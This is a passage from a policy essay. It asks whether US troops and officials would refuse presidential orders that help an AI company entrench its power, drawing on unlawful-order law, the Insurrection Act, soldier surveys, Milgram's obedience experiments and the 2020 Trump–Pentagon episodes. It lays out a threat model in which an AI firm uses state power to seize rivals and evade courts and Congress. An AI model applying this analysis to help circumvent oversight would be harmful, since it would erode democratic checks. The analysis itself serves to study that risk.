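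A drone operator in that campaign received the order through the chain of command, for a military mission, and had reason to believe that government lawyers had approved it. Maurer doubts that an ordinary service member would find it obvious that the order was illegal, even if a judge advocate should. The operator would probably have a defense for obeying and a weak case for refusing.

A memo approving a campaign does not make every order given in it legal. In November 2025 newspapers reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered commanders to kill everyone aboard the first boat, and that a second missile had followed while two men were still alive. Maurer argues that if Hegseth gave that order, the admiral in charge should have refused it. The law-of-war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. So a soldier who could not judge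 whether the campaign was legal could still judge the order to kill survivors, because no secret facts could have made that order legal.

The protection may also expire. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026) discusses how a later administration could decide whom to prosecute for the strikes.

### Troops as police at home

Orders 3 and 4 would have soldiers act as police, which American law normally forbids. Under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, anyone who willfully uses the army or most other parts of the armed forces to enforce the law faces up to two years in prison, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Prosecutors have almost never used the statute, so it restrains the military mainly because commanders and lawyers respect it.

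The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets a president use troops inside a state under any of four triggers:

- Section 251: the state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet, asks for help against an insurrection.
- Section 252: the president "considers" that unlawful obstructions or rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Section 253(1): violence or conspiracy deprives people of their constitutional rights, and the state cannot or will not protect them.
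- Section 253(2): an insurrection, unlawful combination or conspiracy obstructs federal law or the course of justice under it.

The president must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. Congress never defined most of the key words, so in order 3 a president could describe the protesters and state police at the fence as an unlawful combination obstructing a federal program that runs on the company's computers.

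How closely judges would check such a description is in dispute. In *Deference Due?* (Braver, 2026), Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argues that they should defer broadly to the president under only one of the Act's four triggers, section 252, because of its word "considers". Congress rejected deferential language in the first version of the Act in 1792. In 1861 it added the forerunner of "considers" to what is now section 252, to settle a controversy over Lincoln's use of force against the seceding states. It added two more triggers in 1871 without comparable wording. Braver infers that Congress meant judges to decide for themselves whether the conditions for the other three triggers exist. Section 253 also uses "considers", but only about which measures are necessary once the condition is met.

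According to a summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026), Braver thinks even section 252 applies only when officials cannot enforce a real court proceeding, such as an injunction or a warrant, by normal means. He worries most about section 253(2), the broadest trigger, which requires neither a state's request nor a court proceeding. Braver and Desai (2026) argue in *Why the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* that the drafting history of section 253(2) substantially limits the president. In *Eliminating the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Triggers and Deference* (2026), Braver wants Congress to remove it altogether.

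Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, takes the opposing view of current law. In *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military*, from the newsletter Executive Functions, he writes that the president's domestic powers have broad, easily satisfied triggers that "demand significant judicial deference". He calls these powers dangerous and regrets that Congress did not reform them.

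The main precedent on the president's side is *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a militiaman, ignored a presidential call to serve in the War of 1812, and a court-martial fined him. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists and that his decision is "conclusive upon all other persons". In 2025 the Trump administration used this sentence to argue that courts could not review its National Guard deployments at all.

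Croner (2026), a former litigator for the National Security Agency, answers in *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act* that Story was worried about discipline if every militiaman could judge for himself whether a call to arms was justified during a foreign invasion. Appeals courts agreed that they could review the deployments, but gave the president great deference. Braver has the better argument from the text, but Goldsmith's position looks stronger as a forecast of how courts will rule, because the statute in the deployment cases did not use "considers" in its triggers either, and the judges still deferred.

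This dispute does little to help a soldier. Even the narrowest reading of *Martin v. Mott*, which lets judges question the president's decision that an emergency exists, doesn't let a militiaman like Mott question it.

The ban on troops at polling places leaves the president much less discretion. Any officer or federal official who sends or keeps "troops or armed men" where an election is taking place faces up to five years in prison and disqualification from federal office. The only exception is to repel armed enemies of the United States. Voss and Orpett (2026), in *The Insurrection Act Is No Exception to the Troops-at-Polls Ban*, argue that the ban holds even when a president has invoked the Insurrection Act. A lieutenant ordered to send troops to a polling place could tell from the location that the order was illegal. None of the five test orders involves an election, but a company that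 wanted its power to outlast the president might need to control one.

### Lawful orders that do damage

Most of what the company would want falls outside these prohibitions. Shulkitas, whose proposal for written objections came up among the theories of civilian control, calls what the law misses "constitutional corrosion". He defines it as using lawful discretion to disable an institution's independent role, or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person. A branch of government that merely loses a contest with another has not suffered corrosion. Order 1 would meet the definition if the reports were how Congress learned what the company was doing.

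Shulkitas wants officers to sign their objections. A signature makes an objection more credible, but it also lets the president's appointees see whom to reassign before the next order. Federal law forbids reprisals against troops who write to Congress or an inspector general, but the people who investigate reprisals work for the same government. The proposal raises less concern about officers picking and choosing among lawful orders, because the commander still decides.

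*The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) argues that officers should refuse even some lawful orders. Braver spent six months observing a military college, interviewed the writers of army doctrine, and examined the case of an officer who defied an order about transgender troops. He found an influential belief that officers swear loyalty to the Constitution's ideals and should reject any order that is "illegal, unethical or immoral". Braver thinks this belief invites too much disobedience. He would have officers refuse only orders that are illegal or "manifestly unethical", report the refusal at once, and risk punishment.

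The courts that convicted New and Lakin would not protect such an officer, since the Manual for Courts-Martial rules out conscience as an excuse for disobeying a lawful order. Braver accepts this, and the risk of conviction may keep frivolous refusals rare. A harder problem is that he bases the officer's authority on professional expertise. Officers are experts in the use of force but have no special knowledge of whether an AI company's staff should see classified files, so his theory suits order 4 much better than order 2.

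Maurer would change the law itself. His draft statute would make an order unlawful if it met any of five conditions:

- It directs a crime or a violation of federal law, state law or a treaty.
- It violates the recipient's own rights.
- It exceeds the authority of the person who gave it.
- It conflicts with the Constitution, including the division of powers among the branches.
- It is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to serve a valid military purpose.

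Knowingly giving or passing on such an order would become a crime, and so would obeying one. The president is not subject to the military code, so in practice the first person at risk of prosecution would be the officer who relayed his order.

Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, argued in 2020 that the law on unlawful orders was probably as clear as it could be, given the variety of military operations and the number of people who can give orders. He advised any soldier with serious doubts to ask a lawyer, but that advice is weaker when the president has replaced the senior lawyers. Under Maurer's remedy, a private who guessed wrong could be punished for obeying as well as for refusing. Maurer would keep the presumption of lawfulness to reduce this risk, and he concedes that Trump would not sign the bill. Even if the bill passed, an order could meet all five conditions and still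 help to remove a check on power.

German law already has versions of some of these ideas. Under the Soldiers Act of 1956, a soldier must not carry out an order that would involve a crime, although one who does so is guilty only if he recognized the crime or it was obvious. A soldier may also disregard an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. If he wrongly believes that an order is of this kind, the law excuses him when he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to challenge the order through legal channels first. American law does not offer this excuse to a soldier in New's position.

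German courts have also given more weight to conscience. Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project in 2003 because he feared that it would support the American invasion of Iraq, and in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him. Germany's constitution also gives citizens a right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. These rules would make refusal safer in a German version of the scenario, but Germans would still first have to recognize that an order about an AI company was part of an attack on the constitution.

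### Where the five orders fall

Under the rules, the five orders sort roughly as follows. The rules for civilian analysts and security officials differ in detail, but the president has the same authority to give the first two orders no matter who receives them.

| Order | Likely status | Main reason | What a legal opinion could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop reporting on the company | Lawful but corrosive | The president sets intelligence priorities | Hardly needed |
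| 2. Give its staff classified access | Lawful but corrosive | The president controls access to secrets | A national security waiver |
| 3. Guard its data centres | Lawful at first, doubtful once state police bring a warrant | Guarding is routine, but blocking a judge's warrant is not | A claim that the buildings serve a federal function |
| 4. Seize a rival and hold its staff | Unlawful | No warrant and no statute | A claim of foreign sabotage |
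| 5. Defy a court and stop Congress meeting | Manifestly unlawful | Attacks two branches of government | A claim that the ruling is not final and the Capitol is unsafe |

Orders 1 and 2 would become illegal if they included a crime, such as lying to Congress or destroying records, but a careful president would leave such crimes out.

Order 3 could remain lawful for longer than the warrant suggests. Presidents claim an inherent "protective power" to defend federal property and functions with regular troops, without invoking the Insurrection Act. If an agency ran its software in the data centre, lawyers could argue that the building performed a federal function. Maurer, drawing on his own experience, thinks soldiers are least likely to question an order when the person giving it has high rank, the task is routine, and they trust that person. Guard duty ordered by the president would meet at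 least the first two conditions.

Order 4 is plainly unlawful on the facts an outsider would see. The Constitution protects people from unreasonable seizures, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court held a navy captain personally liable for damages after he seized a Danish ship on the president's orders, because Congress had not allowed such seizures. A colonel with a good judge advocate would know at least the outline of this. But a secret legal opinion could describe the rival's engineers as foreign agents preparing an attack and also invoke the Insurrection Act. Forces that had already killed people at sea relying on a memo might regard a few nights' detention as mild. The soldiers at the door would know only that lawyers had approved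 the raid, and most would have a defense if they obeyed.

Order 5 is the hardest to disguise, though lawyers could try to disguise each half separately. They could advise that the court's ruling bound only the officials it named, or had no effect while an appeal was pending. Either claim would sound technical enough to leave many officials unsure. Commanders could describe the cordon around the Capitol as an evacuation after a bomb threat. Troops might believe that for an afternoon, but after a day or two members of Congress would be at the barriers telling them that nobody had found a bomb. Anyone who stayed after that would struggle to plead ignorance. Under Article 94, joining others in a violent disturbance meant to overthrow lawful civil authority is sedition, which carries the same maximum penalty as mutiny.

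## What soldiers say they would do, and what obedience experiments found

The duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order works only if soldiers recognize such an order and then refuse it. Surveys suggest that most American troops could recognize one but are much less sure that they would refuse it. Obedience experiments suggest that people overestimate their willingness to refuse.

### What 818 service members said

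Between 13 and 30 June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty members of the US forces. Carpenter and Santoso's *Just follow orders or obey the law?* reports that 9% would "obey any order", another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. The remaining 80% matches the lab's best-known figure. UMass Amherst (2025) describes that figure as the share of troops who understand their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders, which is different from the share who expect to refuse.

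The lab also asked the troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About 25% wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were "obviously" wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and another 8% mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40% gave specific examples. Harming civilians was by far the most common, at 26%. Others included torturing prisoners and harming American troops.

None of the answers that Carpenter and Santoso quote resembles orders 1, 2 or 3, which involve a halted intelligence report, a contractor with a password and a guard post outside a data centre. One respondent listed "punishing others without legal process", which comes close to order 4, holding a rival firm's staff without a warrant. Another would disobey an order to harm or oppress American civilians in clear violation of the Constitution, which could cover part of order 5. The survey is therefore relevant to orders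 4 and 5 at most, and to order 4 only if the soldiers don't believe the story about foreign agents.

Only a third to a half of the troops said they would refuse to torture a prisoner, kill civilians by shooting or starving them, or destroy a city with a nuclear weapon. The answers also depended on what the troops had just been asked or told. When the question about the nuclear bomb came first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. In a separate test, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

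These shifts are encouraging, because a few minutes' thought about the law made refusal more likely. But a president's staff can also influence what soldiers think about before a mission, and a briefing that began with the Justice Department's approval might make them more likely to obey. Some respondents had lost confidence in American law as a guide. One predicted that Trump would issue illegal orders, and another wrote that "the new laws will allow it". More of them cited international law than US law as the standard for judging an order. International law clearly forbids massacres, but it gives a soldier little help in deciding whether a company's engineers may read classified files.

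Carpenter and Santoso call their results preliminary and do not explain how they recruited the 818 respondents, so it is hard to know how well the sample represents the armed forces. Carpenter, quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question". Some respondents said they would confront their superiors, while others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, leaving without permission or "becoming violently ill". Such evasions would slow a raid that needed every soldier but would have little effect if the commander had people to spare.

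### Lawful orders that officers think wrong

Orders 1 and 2 are probably lawful, so a survey about illegal orders does not cover them. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports a more relevant survey, which asked 221 officers at three war colleges about orders that were legal but immoral or disastrous. The officers, surveyed between August 2020 and May 2021, were mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels with about 20 years' service. Just over 87% agreed that senior officers could disobey such an order and still be loyal to a higher good, so few of them accept Feaver's view that civilians have a right to be wrong.

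The question in these surveys that most resembles the AI scenario asked officers to imagine being the senior military adviser when civilian leaders give orders "to politicize the military, positioning it to support one faction" during civil unrest. About 55% said they would be likely or very likely to resign. When the order was to intern citizens from "high-threat countries", which the Supreme Court had approved in the imagined case, 43% said so. The Court's approval evidently did not make the order acceptable to many of these officers, so a secret legal memo might not either.

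Resignation would not necessarily stop the order, though. If each general had a 55% chance of resigning over it, a president who could try three in turn would find a willing one 83% of the time. When the survey asked what officers would do before resigning or being fired, about 66% supported going around the chain of command and 35% supported "slow-rolling", or delaying the order from inside. About one in five would take active steps to undermine it. Only about 15% were inclined to disobey openly and then resign or wait to be fired.

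The question also removed the hardest part of the problem, which is recognizing what an order is for. It stated that the purpose was partisan, and officers were instructed to assume "high confidence that your assessment is correct". In practice, a colonel who received order 3 would be told only that a building needed guarding. Only 18% of the students at the three colleges answered, and people who care about dissent may have been more likely to reply.

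Brooks, Golby and Urben (2021) argue in *Crisis of Command* that the American military already implements presidents' guidance selectively, and that generals wrongly delay lawful decisions they dislike. In *Twice the Citizen*, Risa Brooks uses three surveys to link military personnel's belief that they are superior to civilians with weaker civilian control. An officer who delays order 2 because he distrusts politicians in general might also delay an honest president's order to investigate the company.

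### Troops at home and party loyalty

Most officers in one survey disapproved of sending troops to domestic unrest, even when the order is legal. *Who Would Support Deploying the Military to Domestic Protests?* (Hanson and Knuppe, 2024) compared American voters with mid-career officers at the US Naval War College. It asked them about a crowd trying to stop a state from certifying an election and about a riot after a police shooting. Between 60% and 75% of the voters approved of sending troops, but only 25% of the officers did, and 72% disapproved. Most of the officers wanted a forceful response from heavily armed police instead.

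The military sample was small, at 137 officers. Several of them wrongly told the researchers that any such deployment would be illegal, when both scenarios fitted exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act. If the officers' opposition rested on that mistake, a military lawyer could quickly remove it. But officers with more than 20 years' service were about 15 percentage points less likely than their juniors to support a deployment in each scenario, and civilian relatives of troops were no more opposed than other voters. Hanson and Knuppe conclude that the opposition comes mostly from professional commitment built up over a career.

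In both scenarios the governor had agreed to the deployment, whereas in order 3 the state's own police might be on the other side of the fence. Officers would presumably like that even less, but Hanson and Knuppe expect officers who object to deflect and delay more than to refuse outright. The soldiers at the fence would also mostly be junior and enlisted, and this survey covered neither group.

Randomly varying the protesters' party made no significant difference to the officers' answers. Other evidence suggests that party does matter. Most senior officers in 1976 did not identify with a party, but by 2017–2020 nearly three-quarters did, according to Brooks and colleagues. In *Following Orders or Following the Oath?*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2024) surveyed 1,470 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and found that they endorsed professional norms selectively, when the norms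 did not clash with their partisan identities.

Part of that survey was a list experiment, which measures support for an unpopular view without revealing who holds it. Researchers show everyone a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. Some lists include one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts shows roughly what share of people agree with it. Asked this way, many cadets supported following civilian orders at odds with democratic traditions. Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020) reports that 28% of cadets in the survey indicated they would not resist orders threatening those traditions. Eugene Fidell, a military justice expert, called the question vague and warned against inferring what cadets would do with a real order. The cadets were also second-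 and third-year students who had not yet served as officers, and the Naval War College results suggest that views harden with service.

*Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield, March 2026) describes an experiment that presented American service members with a president's attack on democracy. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. When a bipartisan Congress sent a message defending democracy, they became more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but a similar message from military leaders had no effect. If this holds outside the experiment, a general's public warning about the company would do less to encourage disobedience than a joint statement by both parties, and a president whose party stayed loyal could prevent such a statement.

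General discontent among troops is a poorer guide to whether they would disobey orders, because soldiers often fight in wars they oppose. Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026) reports a poll by a progressive veterans' group in which 49% of serving troops, veterans and family members opposed the use of the military in the Iran war. The poll also combined people under orders with people who are not, and veterans can think quite differently from serving troops. The national survey in *Understanding the Impact of Military Service on Support for Insurrection* found veterans nearly twice as likely as similar non-veterans to hold strongly insurrectionist views.

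### Milgram's experiments

All these surveys ask people to predict their own behavior, and such predictions proved badly wrong in their best-known test. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. A rigged draw made each volunteer the "teacher". An actor playing the "learner" sat in another room and gave wrong answers. For each mistake the teacher had to press the next switch on a machine marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the first published version, 26 of 40 men, or 65%, went to 450 volts.

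Milgram also described the procedure to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults, and asked where they would stop. All expected to stop before the end. The psychiatrists guessed that about one person in a thousand would continue to the end.

The troops in the 2025 survey were less confident that they would refuse than Milgram's audiences were, since more than half said they would bomb a city on command. Soldiers know that their training makes refusal hard, so their forecasts may be more realistic. But if they also overestimate their willingness to disobey, even fewer would refuse than the survey suggests.

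Milgram then changed one feature at a time, and obedience varied enormously.

| Version of the experiment | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Volunteer did a side task while someone else pressed the switches | 93% |
| Learner in another room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | About 20% |
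| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters gave contradictory orders | 0% |

The last result gives the most hope that soldiers would refuse order 5. When one experimenter told participants to stop and the other told them to continue, almost everyone stopped immediately. A president's order that contradicts a court ruling creates a similar conflict, but only if soldiers see the judge's authority as equal to the president's. Order 1 creates no such conflict, because nobody outside the agency knows about it.

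In the telephone version, some volunteers gave weaker shocks than the experimenter demanded and assured him that they were following instructions. This fits Feaver's model of officers who shirk when nobody is watching. In the version with the highest obedience, volunteers contributed to the harm without inflicting it themselves, as would most of the people carrying out orders 1 to 3.

### Replications and criticisms

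Ethical rules now forbid a full repetition of Milgram's experiment, so later researchers have stopped earlier. Jerry Burger (2009), at Santa Clara University in California, ended his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. At that point, 70% of volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people pressed every button up to a similar point.

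Burger found weaker evidence that one person's refusal leads others to refuse. When his volunteers first watched someone else refuse, 63% were still ready to go on, compared with 70% without that example, and the difference could easily have been chance. Milgram's 10% came from a version in which two people refused, both after the learner had begun to protest. A single colonel who refused order 4 might therefore have less influence than Milgram's result suggests, especially if she refused before anyone could see harm.

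Critics have long doubted that Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed his records and found that people convinced of the learner's pain were more likely to stop. If they are right, the 65% overstates how many people will knowingly hurt a stranger. But it may still be a fair guide to how people behave when they can tell themselves that nobody is being harmed, which orders 1 to 3 make very easy.

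Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher also dispute Milgram's explanation, arguing that volunteers continued because they identified with the scientist and his goals, not simply because they submitted to authority. In Burger's study, the fourth prompt, the only one that was plainly an order, failed every time the experimenter used it. If they are right, a president would gain more by persuading troops that the company was protecting the country from China than by commanding them.

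The laboratory also differs from an army in ways that could make soldiers either more or less likely to obey than Milgram's volunteers. A soldier who refuses risks prison, whereas the volunteers could leave without punishment and keep their payment. But an officer may have a day to decide and a legal adviser to consult, while the volunteers had minutes and no one to ask.

Studies with less dramatic harm more closely resemble orders 1 and 2. In the 1980s, Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers of Utrecht University told volunteers to make upsetting remarks to a job applicant during a test, although the remarks would apparently cost him the job. More than 90% made all of them. Obedience fell sharply in a later version in which the volunteers would be legally liable for the damage. A legal opinion that shields officials from prosecution, or a president's promise of a pardon, would remove that restraint.

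In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a caller posing as a doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses, who did not know him, and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade taking such an order by telephone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug before researchers stopped them, although 10 of 12 other nurses had said they would refuse. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a familiar drug and nurses who could consult their colleagues, only 2 of 18 were prepared to give it. Like the nurses, a security officer who receives order 2 has a superior telling him to ignore written rules. He would be more likely to resist if he understood what the company's tools could do and could discuss the order with someone. A president could prevent that discussion by classifying the order.

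## The United States in 2020: the Insurrection Act debate and the election

In 2020, senior American officials twice faced situations similar to those in the survey questions. In June, President Trump pressed them to send active-duty troops against protesters. After he lost the November election, some of his allies wanted the military to seize voting machines. He never formally gave either order, so these episodes are good evidence of how officials behave while they expect an order, but much weaker evidence of whether they would refuse one.

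### The demand for 10,000 troops

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the country. Most were peaceful, but on the night of 31 May rioters near the White House set a fire in the basement of St. John's Church, and bricks hit five National Guard soldiers in the head.

The next morning Trump summoned Defense Secretary Mark Esper, Attorney General William Barr and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He demanded 10,000 active-duty troops on the streets immediately, and all three men objected, according to a senior administration official quoted in CBS News' *Trump demanded 10,000 active-duty troops deploy to streets*. An Associated Press account in Military Times, citing a senior defense official, gives the same figure. *Inside the War Between Trump and His Generals* (Glasser and Baker, 2022) adds that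 he wanted to send the 82nd Airborne Division, a combat unit, and to put Milley personally in charge. He also asked Milley whether troops could shoot protesters "in the legs or something".

Barr called the CBS account "completely false" and said that Trump had never suggested deploying regular troops at that point. Alyssa Farah, the White House director of strategic communications, wrote that she had been in the meeting and that Trump had asked for a surge of the National Guard, "not active duty". The officials who described the demand spoke anonymously, a few days after a photograph had embarrassed Esper and Milley, so they had a reason to portray the Pentagon as a restraint. The exact figure is therefore open to doubt, but Trump was clearly interested in using regular troops, since he said in the Rose Garden that evening that if a city or state failed to act, "I will deploy the United States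 military".

Esper and Milley argued that the violent groups were small enough for civilian police to handle. They also offered Trump the National Guard as a substitute for federal troops. On a call later that morning, they urged governors to send Guard units, hoping to stall his move to use federal troops. Ryan McCarthy, the civilian secretary of the army, spent the day looking for Guard units that could reach Washington quickly. He found 300 more soldiers for that night, and troops eventually came from 11 states. "We did everything we could to not cross that line," he said afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon defused Trump's threat to invoke the Insurrection Act* (2020).

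This plan needed governors to cooperate, but some rejected Esper's request to send their Guard forces to the capital, as Defense One's *Esper Opposes Insurrection Act Use* (2020) reports. The official who spoke to CBS thought that active-duty troops would have been all over the country if the governors had not called up the Guard.

Meanwhile the Pentagon prepared to obey by moving about 1,600 active-duty soldiers from Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Drum in New York to bases just outside Washington. Some were military police, but others were combat infantry with no training in police work, according to Hennigan (2020), in *Pulled Into Yet Another Political Battle, the Pentagon Finally Pushes Back*. The units arrived as ordered, with no reported refusals. If Trump had signed the proclamation that the Insurrection Act requires, he would have had troops within a short drive of the White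 House, under commanders who had so far followed every instruction.

### Lafayette Square

Early that evening police used pepper balls and riot shields to force protesters out of Lafayette Square, the park between the White House and St. John's Church. Minutes later Trump walked across it with Esper and Milley and held up a Bible for photographers outside the church. Milley wore combat fatigues because he had expected to spend the night with troops. He realized on the way that he should not be there and left before the photograph, but television cameras had already shown him walking behind the president. Esper first claimed he had thought they were going to visit troops and inspect damage in the park. Two days later he said he had known they were going to the church, but not what would happen there.

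The Interior Department's inspector general later concluded that the evidence "did not support a finding" that police had cleared the park for the photograph, according to CBS News' *Watchdog finds clearing of protesters from Lafayette Park wasn't for Trump photo* (2021). The Park Police had wanted to let a contractor put up fencing. Wayne (2021) cautions that the review was not a definitive account of the day.

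Whatever the reason for the clearing, Esper and Milley resisted a demand they recognized as dangerous that morning, then helped create an image of military support for the president that evening. Nobody had ordered them to do anything unlawful. An officer who joined a company's executives for a tour of the data centre in order 3 could make the same mistake, because he too might learn the purpose of the visit only after the cameras arrived.

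The Guard was also less gentle than the word "substitute" suggests. Its soldiers stood behind the police in the park and, in their commander's words, "held the line". That night Guard helicopters flew low over protesters, blasting them with air and debris. The House January 6 Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*, based on interviews with 24 witnesses, traces this to a garbled order. Commanders had meant the helicopters for surveillance, but the instruction reached one pilot as "fly low and loud to deter looters". General Walter Piatt, who directed the army staff, called the pilot a very competent officer who believed this was his mission. By Piatt's account, the pilot carried out an aggressive order that nobody had meant to give, at a time when the most senior people in the Pentagon were trying to limit the use of force.

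Sending the Guard satisfied Trump partly because he wanted a show of strength, which either the Guard or active-duty troops could provide. It put thousands of uniformed soldiers in the capital over the mayor's objections. Substituting one force for another would do much less against the AI company. A general who received order 4 might persuade the president to send federal agents instead of troops. That would keep the army out of the raid, but the company would still get its rival's computers.

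### Speaking out, and staying

On 3 June Esper told reporters at the Pentagon that regular troops should enforce the law only in the "most urgent and dire" situations. "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act," he said. It was his first public break with Trump on policy, though he had made the same argument in private. Because he had now said it publicly, any governor or judge who later questioned a deployment could quote the president's own defense secretary.

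That morning Esper had also ordered 700 paratroopers back to Fort Bragg. Axios' *Esper catches White House off guard with opposition to military use*, citing the Associated Press, puts the number at about 200. He then went to a White House meeting, where Trump was furious with him, and afterwards reversed the order. CBS's source said the reason was a report of a huge march planned for Saturday, not the president's anger. After another calm night, Esper sent the soldiers home again. By his own account, the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, called him three times to make him retract his opposition to using the Act, and threatened him when he would not. Meadows's spokesperson disputed this. Esper therefore gave way on the withdrawal, at least for a day, but did not retract his opposition to using the Act.

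Retired officers could speak more freely because Trump could not dismiss them. Jim Mattis, a Marine general who had resigned as Trump's defense secretary in 2018, condemned the "bizarre photo op". Michael Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that he feared the president would co-opt soldiers for political purposes. Milley, who was still serving, was more careful. He sent commanders a memo reminding them that they had sworn to defend a Constitution that protects free speech and peaceful assembly.

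Milley privately drafted a resignation letter, dated 8 June, that accused Trump of doing "great and irreparable harm" to the country and politicizing the armed forces. He asked many people whether to send it. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, told him to make Trump fire him instead, and to let the White House know that the other chiefs would leave with him. Feaver, who had once taught Milley, also advised him to stay, and suggested that he apologize without blaming Trump, since presidents are allowed to stage political stunts. Milley did so in a speech to military students, saying "I should not have been there". He told his staff that he would "fight from the inside".

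Milley's decision is a useful check on the war-college survey, in which most officers expected to resign if civilian leaders politicized the military. He believed this was happening and wrote a resignation letter, but kept it in his desk. Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, asks what the ethics of an unsent letter are. One reason to stay was that resigning would have let Trump choose the next chairman five months before an election. Esper reasoned in the same way. Apart from the president, only the defense secretary can order troops to deploy, and he did not want someone more compliant to have that power. Both men's concern about their successors fits the model in which a leader keeps trying candidates until one agrees.

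One of Milley's goals for the months ahead was to make sure that nobody used the military on the streets to keep Trump in power. He telephoned the Democratic leaders in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer, to tell them so.

### After the election

Trump fired Esper on 9 November, two days after news organizations called the election for Joe Biden. Christopher Miller, a counterterrorism official, became acting secretary, with Kash Patel, a Trump loyalist, as his chief of staff. Milley threatened to resign in protest, and Esper told him he was the only one left. In the following weeks Milley repeatedly gathered the Joint Chiefs and told his staff that all the chiefs were prepared to threaten to quit together. This addressed the problem Singh describes, in which each commander assumes the others will go along.

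Two days after the firing, Patel handed Milley an order, signed by Trump, to withdraw every remaining American soldier from Afghanistan by 15 January. A retired colonel and a junior White House aide had drafted it, and the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, had never seen it. Milley went to the White House to ask who had advised the president to sign it. Trump's advisers then persuaded him to drop the order, and O'Brien declared it "null and void". A new order called for withdrawing about 2,000 troops instead, a reduction that Milley had also resisted.

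This episode came closer than any other in these months to blocking a signed presidential order, and the order was lawful. A president may withdraw troops from a war, and Trump had promised voters that he would. Milley still fell well short of disobeying, because he objected to a paper that had bypassed everyone whose job was to comment on it, and the president himself changed his mind. But the episode depended on Patel showing Milley the document. An instruction to an intelligence director, such as order 1, might never reach the chairman.

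In December, Michael Flynn, a retired general whom Trump had just pardoned for lying to the FBI, publicly suggested that the military could "rerun" the election in closely contested states. On 18 December he and the lawyer Sidney Powell met Trump in the Oval Office. A draft executive order dated 16 December, which Trump never issued, would have told the defense secretary to "seize, collect, retain and analyze" voting machines and report within 60 days, well after the inauguration. It would also have created a special counsel to bring charges, and Trump considered Powell for the post. Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, testified that he was "vehemently opposed" to appointing her (Military Times, 2022).

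A draft dated 17 December gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security instead, and both drafts called for help from the National Guard. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette describes another version, in which private companies would have taken the machines and their workers could have carried guns. Trump was more directly involved in exploring these plans than the public had known, according to a New York Times report quoted by Election Law Blog.

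This plan is closer to order 4 than anything else proposed in 2020. It targeted election equipment and records rather than a rival company's computers, but it too would have had the state's security forces seize machines without an ordinary warrant, on a claim of tampering that the people carrying out the seizure could not check. The planners evidently saw the Pentagon, Homeland Security and contractors as alternatives, so if one had refused, the order might only have gone to the next. But the documented resistance came from lawyers and advisers in the White House, before any officer had a written order to accept or reject.

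A reporter stopped McCarthy in a Pentagon corridor to ask whether the army planned to seize ballot boxes, and he worried that silence would frighten people. On 18 December he and the army's chief of staff, General James McConville, publicly stated that the military had no role in determining the outcome of an American election. McCarthy expected to lose his job for it, but Trump did not fire him.

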